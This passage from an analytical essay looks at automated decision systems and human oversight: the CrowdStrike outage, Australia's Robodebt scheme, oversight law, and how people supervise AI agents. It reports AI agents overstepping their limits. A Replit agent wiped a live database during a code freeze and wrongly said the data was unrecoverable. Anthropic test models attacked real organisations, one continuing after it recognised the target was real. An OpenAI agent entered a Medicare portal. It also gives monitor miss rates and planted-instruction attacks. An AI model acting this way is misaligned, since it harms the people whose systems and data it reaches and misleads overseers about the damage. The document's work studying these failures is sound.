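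The organisers could accept such failures because they had limited what the systems could affect. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, describes an isolated environment. The systems worked on projects set up for the competition, and their patches went to the organisers for scoring, not to the software's users. Each team had a fixed budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. People coordinated how these flaws were disclosed to the programs' maintainers. The machines therefore carried out every step, but their action was limited to submitting answers that people could discard.

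The scoring tolerated mistakes that would be unacceptable on a live network. A system with 90% accurate submissions on a task lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost 6% of its points and one with 40% lost 13%. The share of points kept fits the formula 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the accuracy. This rule encouraged teams to try things, which suits a research competition, but a company would not keep a system that isolated the wrong machine half the time, however quickly it acted. The competition also did not test how the systems would cope if an opponent changed the evidence while the systems were working.

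### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs on each of a customer's computers. On 19 July 2024 a faulty Falcon update from the company, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

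#### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Falcon received two kinds of update. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. *Rapid response content*, data describing suspicious behaviour to look for, went to every online machine at once, and customers could not delay it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that this second kind of update let the company respond to new threats at operational speed.

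CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of Falcon added a template for detecting attacks that misuse how Windows programs communicate. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the code that used it supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because every test and the first four releases accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read it.

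One of two updates on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved it because the checker was also written for an input of 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the 21st value, it read memory past the end of the list. Part of Falcon runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole machine.

CrowdStrike says that it relied partly on the template's tests in March and on the success of earlier releases, but none of those releases had used the faulty field. Knight Capital's old code had similarly sat unused for years before a reused flag activated it.

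#### Seventy-eight minutes and ten days

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The update disabled an average of about 109,000 machines a minute during those 78 minutes. Withdrawing it protected machines that had not yet received it, but crashed machines needed a corrected file, which they could download only if they stayed running long enough to connect.

Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage* told users to keep restarting, since a machine might download the correction before crashing again. Otherwise, someone had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Microsoft's *KB5042421* warned that this might require a recovery key for the encrypted disk. Microsoft later released a USB tool that automated part of the work, but someone still had to plug it into each machine. By the evening of 29 July, about 99% of the usual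 number of Windows machines running Falcon were online.

| Condition | On 19 July 2024 | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable inputs | The checker assumed 21 values; the program supplied 20 | CrowdStrike checks the number when building and running the program, and tests every field |
| Narrow scope | Data only, but sent to every online machine at once | Staged release; customers choose when and where to accept updates |
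| Reversible action | Withdrawing the file did not revive crashed machines | Microsoft added a way to repair machines remotely when they cannot start |
| Stop control | Worked after 78 minutes, for machines not yet affected | CrowdStrike monitors each stage and can roll the update back |

The update's scope was wider than it looked. CrowdStrike accurately described the content as configuration data rather than code, which may help to explain why the company tested it less. But a computer can crash reading data as easily as running a program, and the number of machines that received the file mattered more than its type.

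#### What staged release would have prevented

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of machines, watches what happens and then sends it to a larger group. If a fault affects a share f of machines, the chance that at least one of n test machines reveals it is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Testers need about 3,000 machines to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that crashes one machine in 1,000. CrowdStrike's fault crashed almost any Windows machine that loaded the file, so a handful of test machines would have been enough to find it. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1,000 customer machines first, the outage would have affected only those machines.

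Staging delays protection for the last group, and attackers can exploit that delay. This could justify shorter stages in an emergency, though even ten minutes on a few hundred machines would have exposed this fault. It is a weak defence of skipping the stages on 19 July, because that update was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, not to respond to an urgent threat.

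Releasing an update in stages can't reveal every fault. If an update wrongly treats a common accounting program as malware, but only at the end of the month, a first group that runs the update on the 19th will notice nothing. A company also has to monitor the right things, and a machine that has crashed may stop reporting. CrowdStrike's new process therefore includes a waiting period at each stage, and the company lists crashes, spikes in false detections and slow performance among the problems to watch for.

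Microsoft now requires similar care from companies in its programme for security vendors. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says they must release updates gradually, monitor the effects and test how they would respond to an incident. It also announces a preview of Windows features that let security products run outside the kernel, where a fault is less likely to bring down the whole machine. CrowdStrike argued in 2024 that moving security products out of the kernel would take significant work, because the kernel lets them see more of what is happening and start before malware does.

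Customers can now also delay rapid updates. A hospital might accept them at once on office computers and a few hours later on the machines in its operating theatres. Its most important machines would then lack the newest protection for those hours. Someone at the hospital therefore has to decide, for each group of machines, whether a faulty update or an attack during the delay is the greater risk, a decision that CrowdStrike in effect made for every customer before July 2024.

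## Robodebt and the automation of judgements about people

Governments also run monitoring loops on people, checking tax returns, benefit claims and visa applications for signs of problems. When such a loop acts wrongly, the person affected has to find out what happened and persuade somebody to reverse it. From 2015 to 2019 Australia ran a loop like this, now known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The method of calculating the debts was unlawful, and Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 debts against 526,000 people.

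A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview, which describes how the Department of Human Services handled suspected overpayments before and after automation.

### The four steps before and after

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declare those earnings to the department, and employers report each worker's pay for the year to the tax office. The department had compared the two sets of figures for years, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment.

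| Step | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Software matches tax and benefit records; an officer obtains pay details from the recipient or employer | Software matches the records; the recipient has to supply anything further |
| Sense-making | An officer works out what the person earned in each fortnight | Software spreads the employer's figure evenly over the period |
| Decision | An officer decides whether there is a debt | Software raises a debt unless the recipient has explained the mismatch |
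| Action | The department recovers the money | The department cuts current benefits, takes tax refunds or sends debt collectors |

Removing the officer also removed the legal power to make an employer hand over pay records. Recipients could only ask for them, and some employers had closed while others were unhelpful. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

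Recipients therefore had to disprove debts that the department had not established. Its letters left out the phone number of the team responsible so that people would have to reply online. Some letters also went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The software treated the lack of a reply as a failure to explain the mismatch, although someone who had moved and never got the letter would not reply whether or not they owed money.

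Even people who replied could end up with a debt. Some logged on and confirmed the employer's figure because it was what they had earned that year, but nobody had warned them that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system had debts calculated by averaging.

### How averaging created debts

Suppose a student has no earnings from July to December and claims benefits for those months. She graduates, starts a job in January and earns $26,000 by the end of June. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so all of this falls in one tax year. Her employer reports the $26,000 without exact dates, and the software divides it by 26 fortnights.

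| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Claimed | Not claimed |
| Real earnings per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |

She correctly declared no earnings in the first 13 fortnights, but the software now has her earning $1,000 in each. To see what that costs her, take a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100:

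benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (earnings − 100)

At $1,000 the benefit is $50, so the software calculates that she received $450 too much in each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $5,850, although she actually owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to $6,435.

Averaging can miss real overpayments too. If a man claims benefits all year, works for one fortnight, earns $2,600 and declares none of it, he has received $500 he was not entitled to. Spread over the year, his pay comes to $100 a fortnight, which is too little to reduce his benefit, so the software finds no debt.

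The method gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few benefit recipients do. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission points out in an article on Austaxpolicy that students are especially unlikely to fit the assumption of steady earnings, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. The department had used averages before, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the figure was right.

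### Whether accurate data would have cured it

Some of Robodebt's data were wrong. The system sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, and it sometimes deleted income that people had declared. But in the student's case every figure is correct to the dollar. The fault lies in sense-making. An annual total does not show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, so checking the $26,000 again would not help.

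Payslips for each fortnight would have shown that the student owed nothing, and officers used to obtain such records before they raised a debt. Even a payslip leaves some room for error, because a wage paid in one fortnight may cover work done in another. Carney describes a 2024 tribunal ruling that the department had apparently allocated a person's earnings to the wrong fortnights. Officials then suspended recovery of the affected overpayments. The British government refused to change its Universal Credit benefit after similar findings, arguing that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

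Parliament might have made averaging lawful, but only by changing the rules years after people had claimed under them. Doing so would also have defeated the purpose of the benefit, which is to support people in the weeks when they have no income. Accurate inputs therefore justify automatic action only if they are also evidence for the particular conclusion the system produces.

### Five years of legal advice

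Government lawyers identified the problem before the scheme began.

| Date | Advice | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | Told ministers that the scheme would need legislation, then told Cabinet it would not and left out averaging |
| Early 2017 | An in-house lawyer approved averaging "as a last resort", citing no statute or case | Used the advice to defend the scheme |
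| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in a draft that the law did not permit it | Never had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors said it could not prove the debt in a court case | Recalculated that debt to zero and sought further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General said averages could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings | Stopped relying on averages alone in November |

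Much of the delay was due to money. The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. In September 2016 the department expanded the scheme from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, without properly evaluating the pilots. Newspapers soon reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and some people first heard of theirs from a debt collector. There were also reports of a young man's suicide. Ministers responded to the coverage by attacking the scheme's critics.

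Deliberate concealment also played a part. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. The other misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The investigation cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal court.

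The Ombudsman's 2017 report criticised Robodebt's technical problems but accepted that its rules followed the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, which helped to keep it going when this outside check should have stopped it.

### Appeals that fixed one debt at a time

Anyone with a debt could in theory have a tribunal review it for free. Carney calculates that about one debt in 2,000 reached a tribunal, or roughly 400 of the 794,000. People first had to go through two internal reviews. They also needed a formal final decision from the department before they could apply, and the department deliberately delayed making one.

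Several tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department corrected the debt in each case but kept averaging other recipients' incomes. It did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them. Two Federal Court cases eventually forced the government to stop.

Appeals fail as a safeguard here partly because of the obstacles to making them and partly because each appeal corrects only one case. If a machine makes the same error in every case, the other errors remain unless somebody has a duty to look for them. Since 2024, a new tribunal has been able to refer such patterns to ministers and heads of departments, who have three months to report what they have done. Carney thinks this is a considerable improvement, but notes that the tribunal did not detect a later fault,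 in which software had been unlawfully cancelling unemployment payments since April 2022.

Carney had criticised Robodebt in print by 2018, and a tribunal member relied on his article, so he is not a neutral observer. But his most worrying argument does not depend on hindsight. The courts ended Robodebt on a point of law, so he imagines a scheme with the same faults but with legislation behind it. He doubts that anything short of a change of government would have ended such a scheme under the arrangements of the time.

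### Compensation and reform

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the remaining debts calculated by averaging. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement that shares $475 million among about 125,000 claimants, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) says this is in addition to an earlier $112 million, and puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says the payments should arrive before the end of 2026, and that ministers plan to legislate to exempt them from tax and benefit income tests.

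Refunds undo only part of the harm. SBS News reports that some recipients went without food, fell into extreme debt or died by suicide. Others spent months proving that they owed nothing.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called for automated decisions to have a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the system works, and rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also proposed a body to audit such systems, and said the benefits agency should not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it.

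Australia has reformed its tribunals but has not yet passed a general law on automated decisions. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework, and in September an independent member of parliament introduced her own bill. From December, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies when they use software to make significant decisions, but not how the software works. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions said publicly that they did so.

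Meanwhile, other departments have automated more. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a tool, compulsory since November 2025, that sets how much support an older person receives. Human assessors visit and collect the information but cannot override the result, and some people whose health had worsened received less support than before. Because people still do the sensing, the process looks human to the person being assessed, but the software makes the judgement. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the bill had not passed the lower house by July.

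### What European and British law requires

European law gives people more explicit protection. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

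The word "solely" left an obvious loophole in the rule, which the EU's Court of Justice largely closed in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither firm would have been answerable under Article 22, because the bank could say its staff had made the decision and SCHUFA could say the bank had.

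By the same reasoning, Article 22 would probably still have applied to Robodebt if a benefits officer had signed every debt notice after seeing only the average. But the court did not say how much weight counts as "strongly". National law can also authorise automated decisions, so Article 22 alone would not stop a government from using a bad method if it legislated for that method and provided some safeguards.

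The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. For most significant decisions, the new rules allow full automation as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". This is a better test than whether a person handled the file, but it is as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The change moves much of the human role from before a decision to after it. It therefore relies more on people's willingness to complain, and hardly any of Robodebt's debts reached a tribunal.

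Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

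High-risk systems include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The duties for these systems were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now start in August 2028.

The Act might not have covered Robodebt anyway. It defines AI by its capacity to infer how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Dividing a salary by 26 is such a rule. A law that applies only to sophisticated software may therefore not cover a simple calculation that does as much damage.

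### Whether a required reviewer changes the outcome

Robodebt's history suggests that adding a person may not prevent bad debts if that person has to apply the same bad rule. In 2015, before the online system existed, staff ran a slower, manual version of the scheme. If a recipient did not respond, they too used the employer's figures to raise a debt.

Staff who can override a machine often don't. From 2014 Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, found that staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Many staff probably did not really check the result, since they reportedly had little time and feared having to justify a change to their managers. A less likely explanation is that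 the software was nearly always right.

Reviewers do better when they have information that the machine lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made some of the software's risk scores wrong. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not take into account. An officer who sees only a recipient's averaged income and the lack of a reply has no such additional information.

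Reviewers also need enough time for each case. If an officer spent half an hour on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly letters, the department would need about 285 people working 35 hours a week. At two minutes per letter it would need 19, but nobody can obtain a payslip in two minutes. A department under pressure to save money could use the smaller team and still satisfy a rule that requires only "human review".

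Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. Having a reviewer then makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets an agency blame the reviewer when the system fails. Ministers similarly cited the Ombudsman's report to defend Robodebt.

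The hotline study suggests that Green's case is too strong if he means that reviewers cannot help, but he is persuasive that a reviewer is not enough. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for a particular decision, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. For Robodebt, comparing a few hundred income averages with real payslips would have exposed the fault without any reviewer.

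Carney doubts that governments would willingly run such tests, because the political and financial pressure behind a savings measure makes them unlikely to announce or pilot it in advance. The audit body that the Royal Commission proposed could make the comparison itself if it had access to the payslips and the power to publish its findings.

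## AI agents, approval prompts and enforced limits

Robodebt's software could only do one calculation and send out the result, whereas an AI *agent* can do much of what its user could do at a keyboard. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic has published much of the available evidence on how people supervise agents, and it has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

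Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to fix a slow checkout page. The agent reads the server's logs (sensing), concludes that old orders are slowing the database (sense-making), chooses to move them to an archive (decision) and runs the commands (action). One general-purpose model directs all four steps. A sprinkler panel can only open valves, but this agent can do anything its tools and passwords allow. The owner's request limits it further only if the model understands what she meant. If the agent deleted the old orders instead, the page would also speed up, but she would lose her sales records.

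### Five ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | How it works | Person's role | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The agent waits for a yes before it acts | In the loop | People stop reading the prompts |
| List of approved actions | Listed actions run at once; the agent asks about others | Out of the loop for listed actions | A broad entry can cover dangerous commands |
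| Screening by a second model | Another model allows or blocks each action | Out of the loop unless the system asks for help | The second model misses some dangerous actions |
| Restricted environment, or *sandbox* | Other software cuts the agent off from certain files and networks | Sets the limits beforehand | Many tasks need an opening, and someone may configure it wrongly |
| Interruption | The agent works while a person watches and can stop it | On the loop | The person has to notice in time |

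Products usually combine several of these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files, and edit those inside the user's project, without a check. These edits are low-risk because programmers can restore earlier versions of their files. A second model screens most other actions, including commands and changes outside the project.

### What people do with approval prompts

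Until August 2026, Claude Code asked its users to approve most actions by default. Anthropic had reported by March that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, gave a figure of 97%. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so users could be checking carefully and still approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for whole tasks, so they seem to pay more attention to a plan than to the individual commands that carry it out.

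Anthropic tested how carefully 1,053 paid professional testers reviewed approval prompts. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that answering prompts made the testers less attentive.

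The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose company's data was at risk. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which would tend to make them more careful. The experiment doesn't give a reliable catch rate for ordinary work, but a safeguard that fails six times out of seven in a test needs other protection behind it.

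Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening.

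That is plausible, but the interruption rate is little evidence of safety. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes going in the wrong direction, but it is little use against a command that deletes a database in a second.

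### How well a second model screens actions

In Claude Code's automatic mode, the screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence whether it approves an action. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Planted instructions can also affect language models that read security logs.

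Screening has two stages. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then reconsiders what the filter flagged. Anthropic measured both kinds of error in early 2026.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Without the second stage, screening would block one harmless action in 12, bringing back the interruptions it was meant to remove. But the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All 52 came from Anthropic staff, who had refused the action or whose sessions someone flagged afterwards.

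In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic found no change to the model's instructions that fixed this without causing worse problems elsewhere. Such errors are hard to avoid when people give permission in ordinary language, because they rarely spell out everything they don't want.

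The later experiment gave better results. Screening blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only six that screening had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. In another test, Apollo Research attacked the screening model with simulated dangerous actions. Anthropic improved the model in response, cutting its miss rate from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure includes some attacks Anthropic had already seen, but the model also improved on a set Anthropic had not seen.

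Anthropic also cites a test by another firm, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models with planted instructions succeeded while screening was on. This result shows little about the effect of screening, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it. In a comparison of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of sessions with screening and 6.3% of those with manual approval. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose screening may have been doing different work.

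None of these tests shows how often screening fails on problems the agent finds hard. Ghanem warns that a checker built from a similar model may share the agent's blind spots.

### The case for fewer approvals

The argument for wider autonomy is that constant approval prompts take up people's time without protecting them much. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day for 100 days, each prompt takes ten seconds to answer, and one in 1,000 of the commands is dangerous. Answering all 20,000 prompts takes the user about 56 hours. If she catches dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers, she stops three of the 20. Screening that catches 89% of them stops 18, but at the error rate Anthropic measured earlier, it also blocks about 80 harmless commands.

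A mistaken block usually does little harm, because the agent can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to go back to the user. Meanwhile, she can spend some of the 56 hours testing the finished work or reviewing plans, which people have been shown to reject.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. In its sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, which supports relaxing approval requirements somewhat. However, that is still about 8,000 actions, and a model judged reversibility from limited context.

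The argument for screening over human approval is strongest when people approve actions carelessly, as most seem to. Anthropic accepts that people who carefully check every action may lose protection by switching to screening, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. It also reports that business customers who use automatic mode complete about 25% more pieces of code, but the keenest users probably adopted it first, so the mode may not explain the whole difference.

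Software is also an unusually favourable case, because programmers can test an agent's work before releasing it and restore an old version if it fails, whereas an agent that emails the wrong customer cannot take the email back. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its apps on individual and team plans, although the data it published covered only Claude Code.

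### What developers would hand over

Professional programmers mostly want to keep the final decision. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work over the next few years. 448 people gave 1,535 usable responses about particular tasks, and the researchers sorted each response by the most autonomy the person would accept from AI.

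In 74% of responses, the developer kept the decision, choosing to work without AI, use it only for suggestions, or let it produce work that required their approval. The median answer was to let AI produce the work with required approval. In another 10%, the developer would let AI decide unless they vetoed it, and in 16% they would let it act with minimal human involvement.

| Kind of work | Median limit | Odds of accepting more autonomy, compared with development |
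|---|---|---|
| Development, such as coding and fixing bugs | AI produces, developer approves | 1 |
| Quality and risk, such as testing and security checks | AI produces, developer approves | 1.67 |
| Infrastructure and operations | AI produces, developer approves | 0.79 (not significant) |
| Design and planning | AI suggests | 0.42 |
| Mentoring, learning, communication and documentation | AI suggests | 0.33 |

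Developers gave different reasons for limiting AI in different tasks. They said design mistakes were hard to reverse, and many thought mentoring should stay human however good the software became. People who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, while those who found a task more demanding were more willing to let AI make the decisions. The latter is a little worrying because tasks that are hard to do are often hard to check.

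The survey measures preferences at one company that encourages the use of AI. Three AI models sorted the written answers into levels, though two researchers rechecked a sample and agreed closely with them. The larger limitation is that developers who want to approve an agent's work may not review it properly. A developer could sincerely want approval to be required and still accept 97% of the prompts.

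### The database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a *code freeze*, a period when nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

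The freeze was an instruction to a language model. The agent could still alter the live database, and no separate software checked whether a freeze was in force. Lemkin complained afterwards that Replit gave him no way to enforce one. With an enforced limit, such as a password that allowed the agent only to read the live database, the database would have rejected the command, whatever the agent had concluded about the freeze.

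| | Instruction | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "Make no changes during the freeze" | The agent's account cannot write to the live database |
| What applies it | The model that is doing the work | Separate software |
| If the model misreads the situation | The action may go ahead | The action fails |
| How to test it | Try many situations and count the failures | Attempt the forbidden action and confirm that it fails |

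An instruction can express things that an access rule cannot, such as "don't annoy our oldest customers", but it is a poor choice for a prohibition simple enough for a database to enforce by itself.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. Replit kept earlier saved states of the project, or *snapshots*, and he successfully restored one. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data. The episode is a good reason to test recovery before an accident, and not to rely on the system that caused the damage to judge whether it can be undone.

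Restoring a snapshot loses any changes made after it was taken, so a shop that saves its database once a day could lose a day's orders. The agent must also be unable to delete the snapshots, since deleting them along with the database can make the loss permanent.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating agents' development databases from live ones, and said it was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. Neither safeguard relies on the model's judgement. Asking Lemkin to approve every command might also have prevented the deletion, but only if he had recognised the dangerous one among the others.

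### Tests that reached real systems

Separate software protects people only if it enforces the limits its owners think it does. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that models in some of its own safety tests had internet access it didn't know about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

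Models then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

Lemkin's instruction accurately stated what he wanted, but Anthropic's statement about the internet was false. It probably made matters worse, because the models took it as evidence that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted systems would probably have prevented the incidents. A list would have helped, but the test environment should still have blocked every system not on it.

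The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal test model, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

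Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by that last result. But three incidents in different exercises are not enough evidence that newer models are safer, and a model that halts itself does not remove the need for an independent stop control. During one incident, an outside service's automatic security checks took about an hour to remove something the model had put online.

The earliest incidents took place in April, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for about three months. The company started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected anything. *Anthropic AI Models Breach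 Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some AI training.

Reading a sample of the records would probably not have found the problem sooner. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organisations, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six. An automatic alarm for any internet traffic from a supposedly isolated test would have gone off the first time, without anyone having to judge what the model was trying to do.

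### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover that one of its agents had entered an Australian government website. The internal agent had been assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released to parliament. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from a government institute, the agent gained access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

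The portal belongs to Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
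| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident only by looking back through billions of test and training runs, so nobody could stop the agent while it was inside the portal. A person asked to research medical spending would have little doubt that breaking into a government website is off limits. As with the code freeze, that limit depended on how the model interpreted its task.

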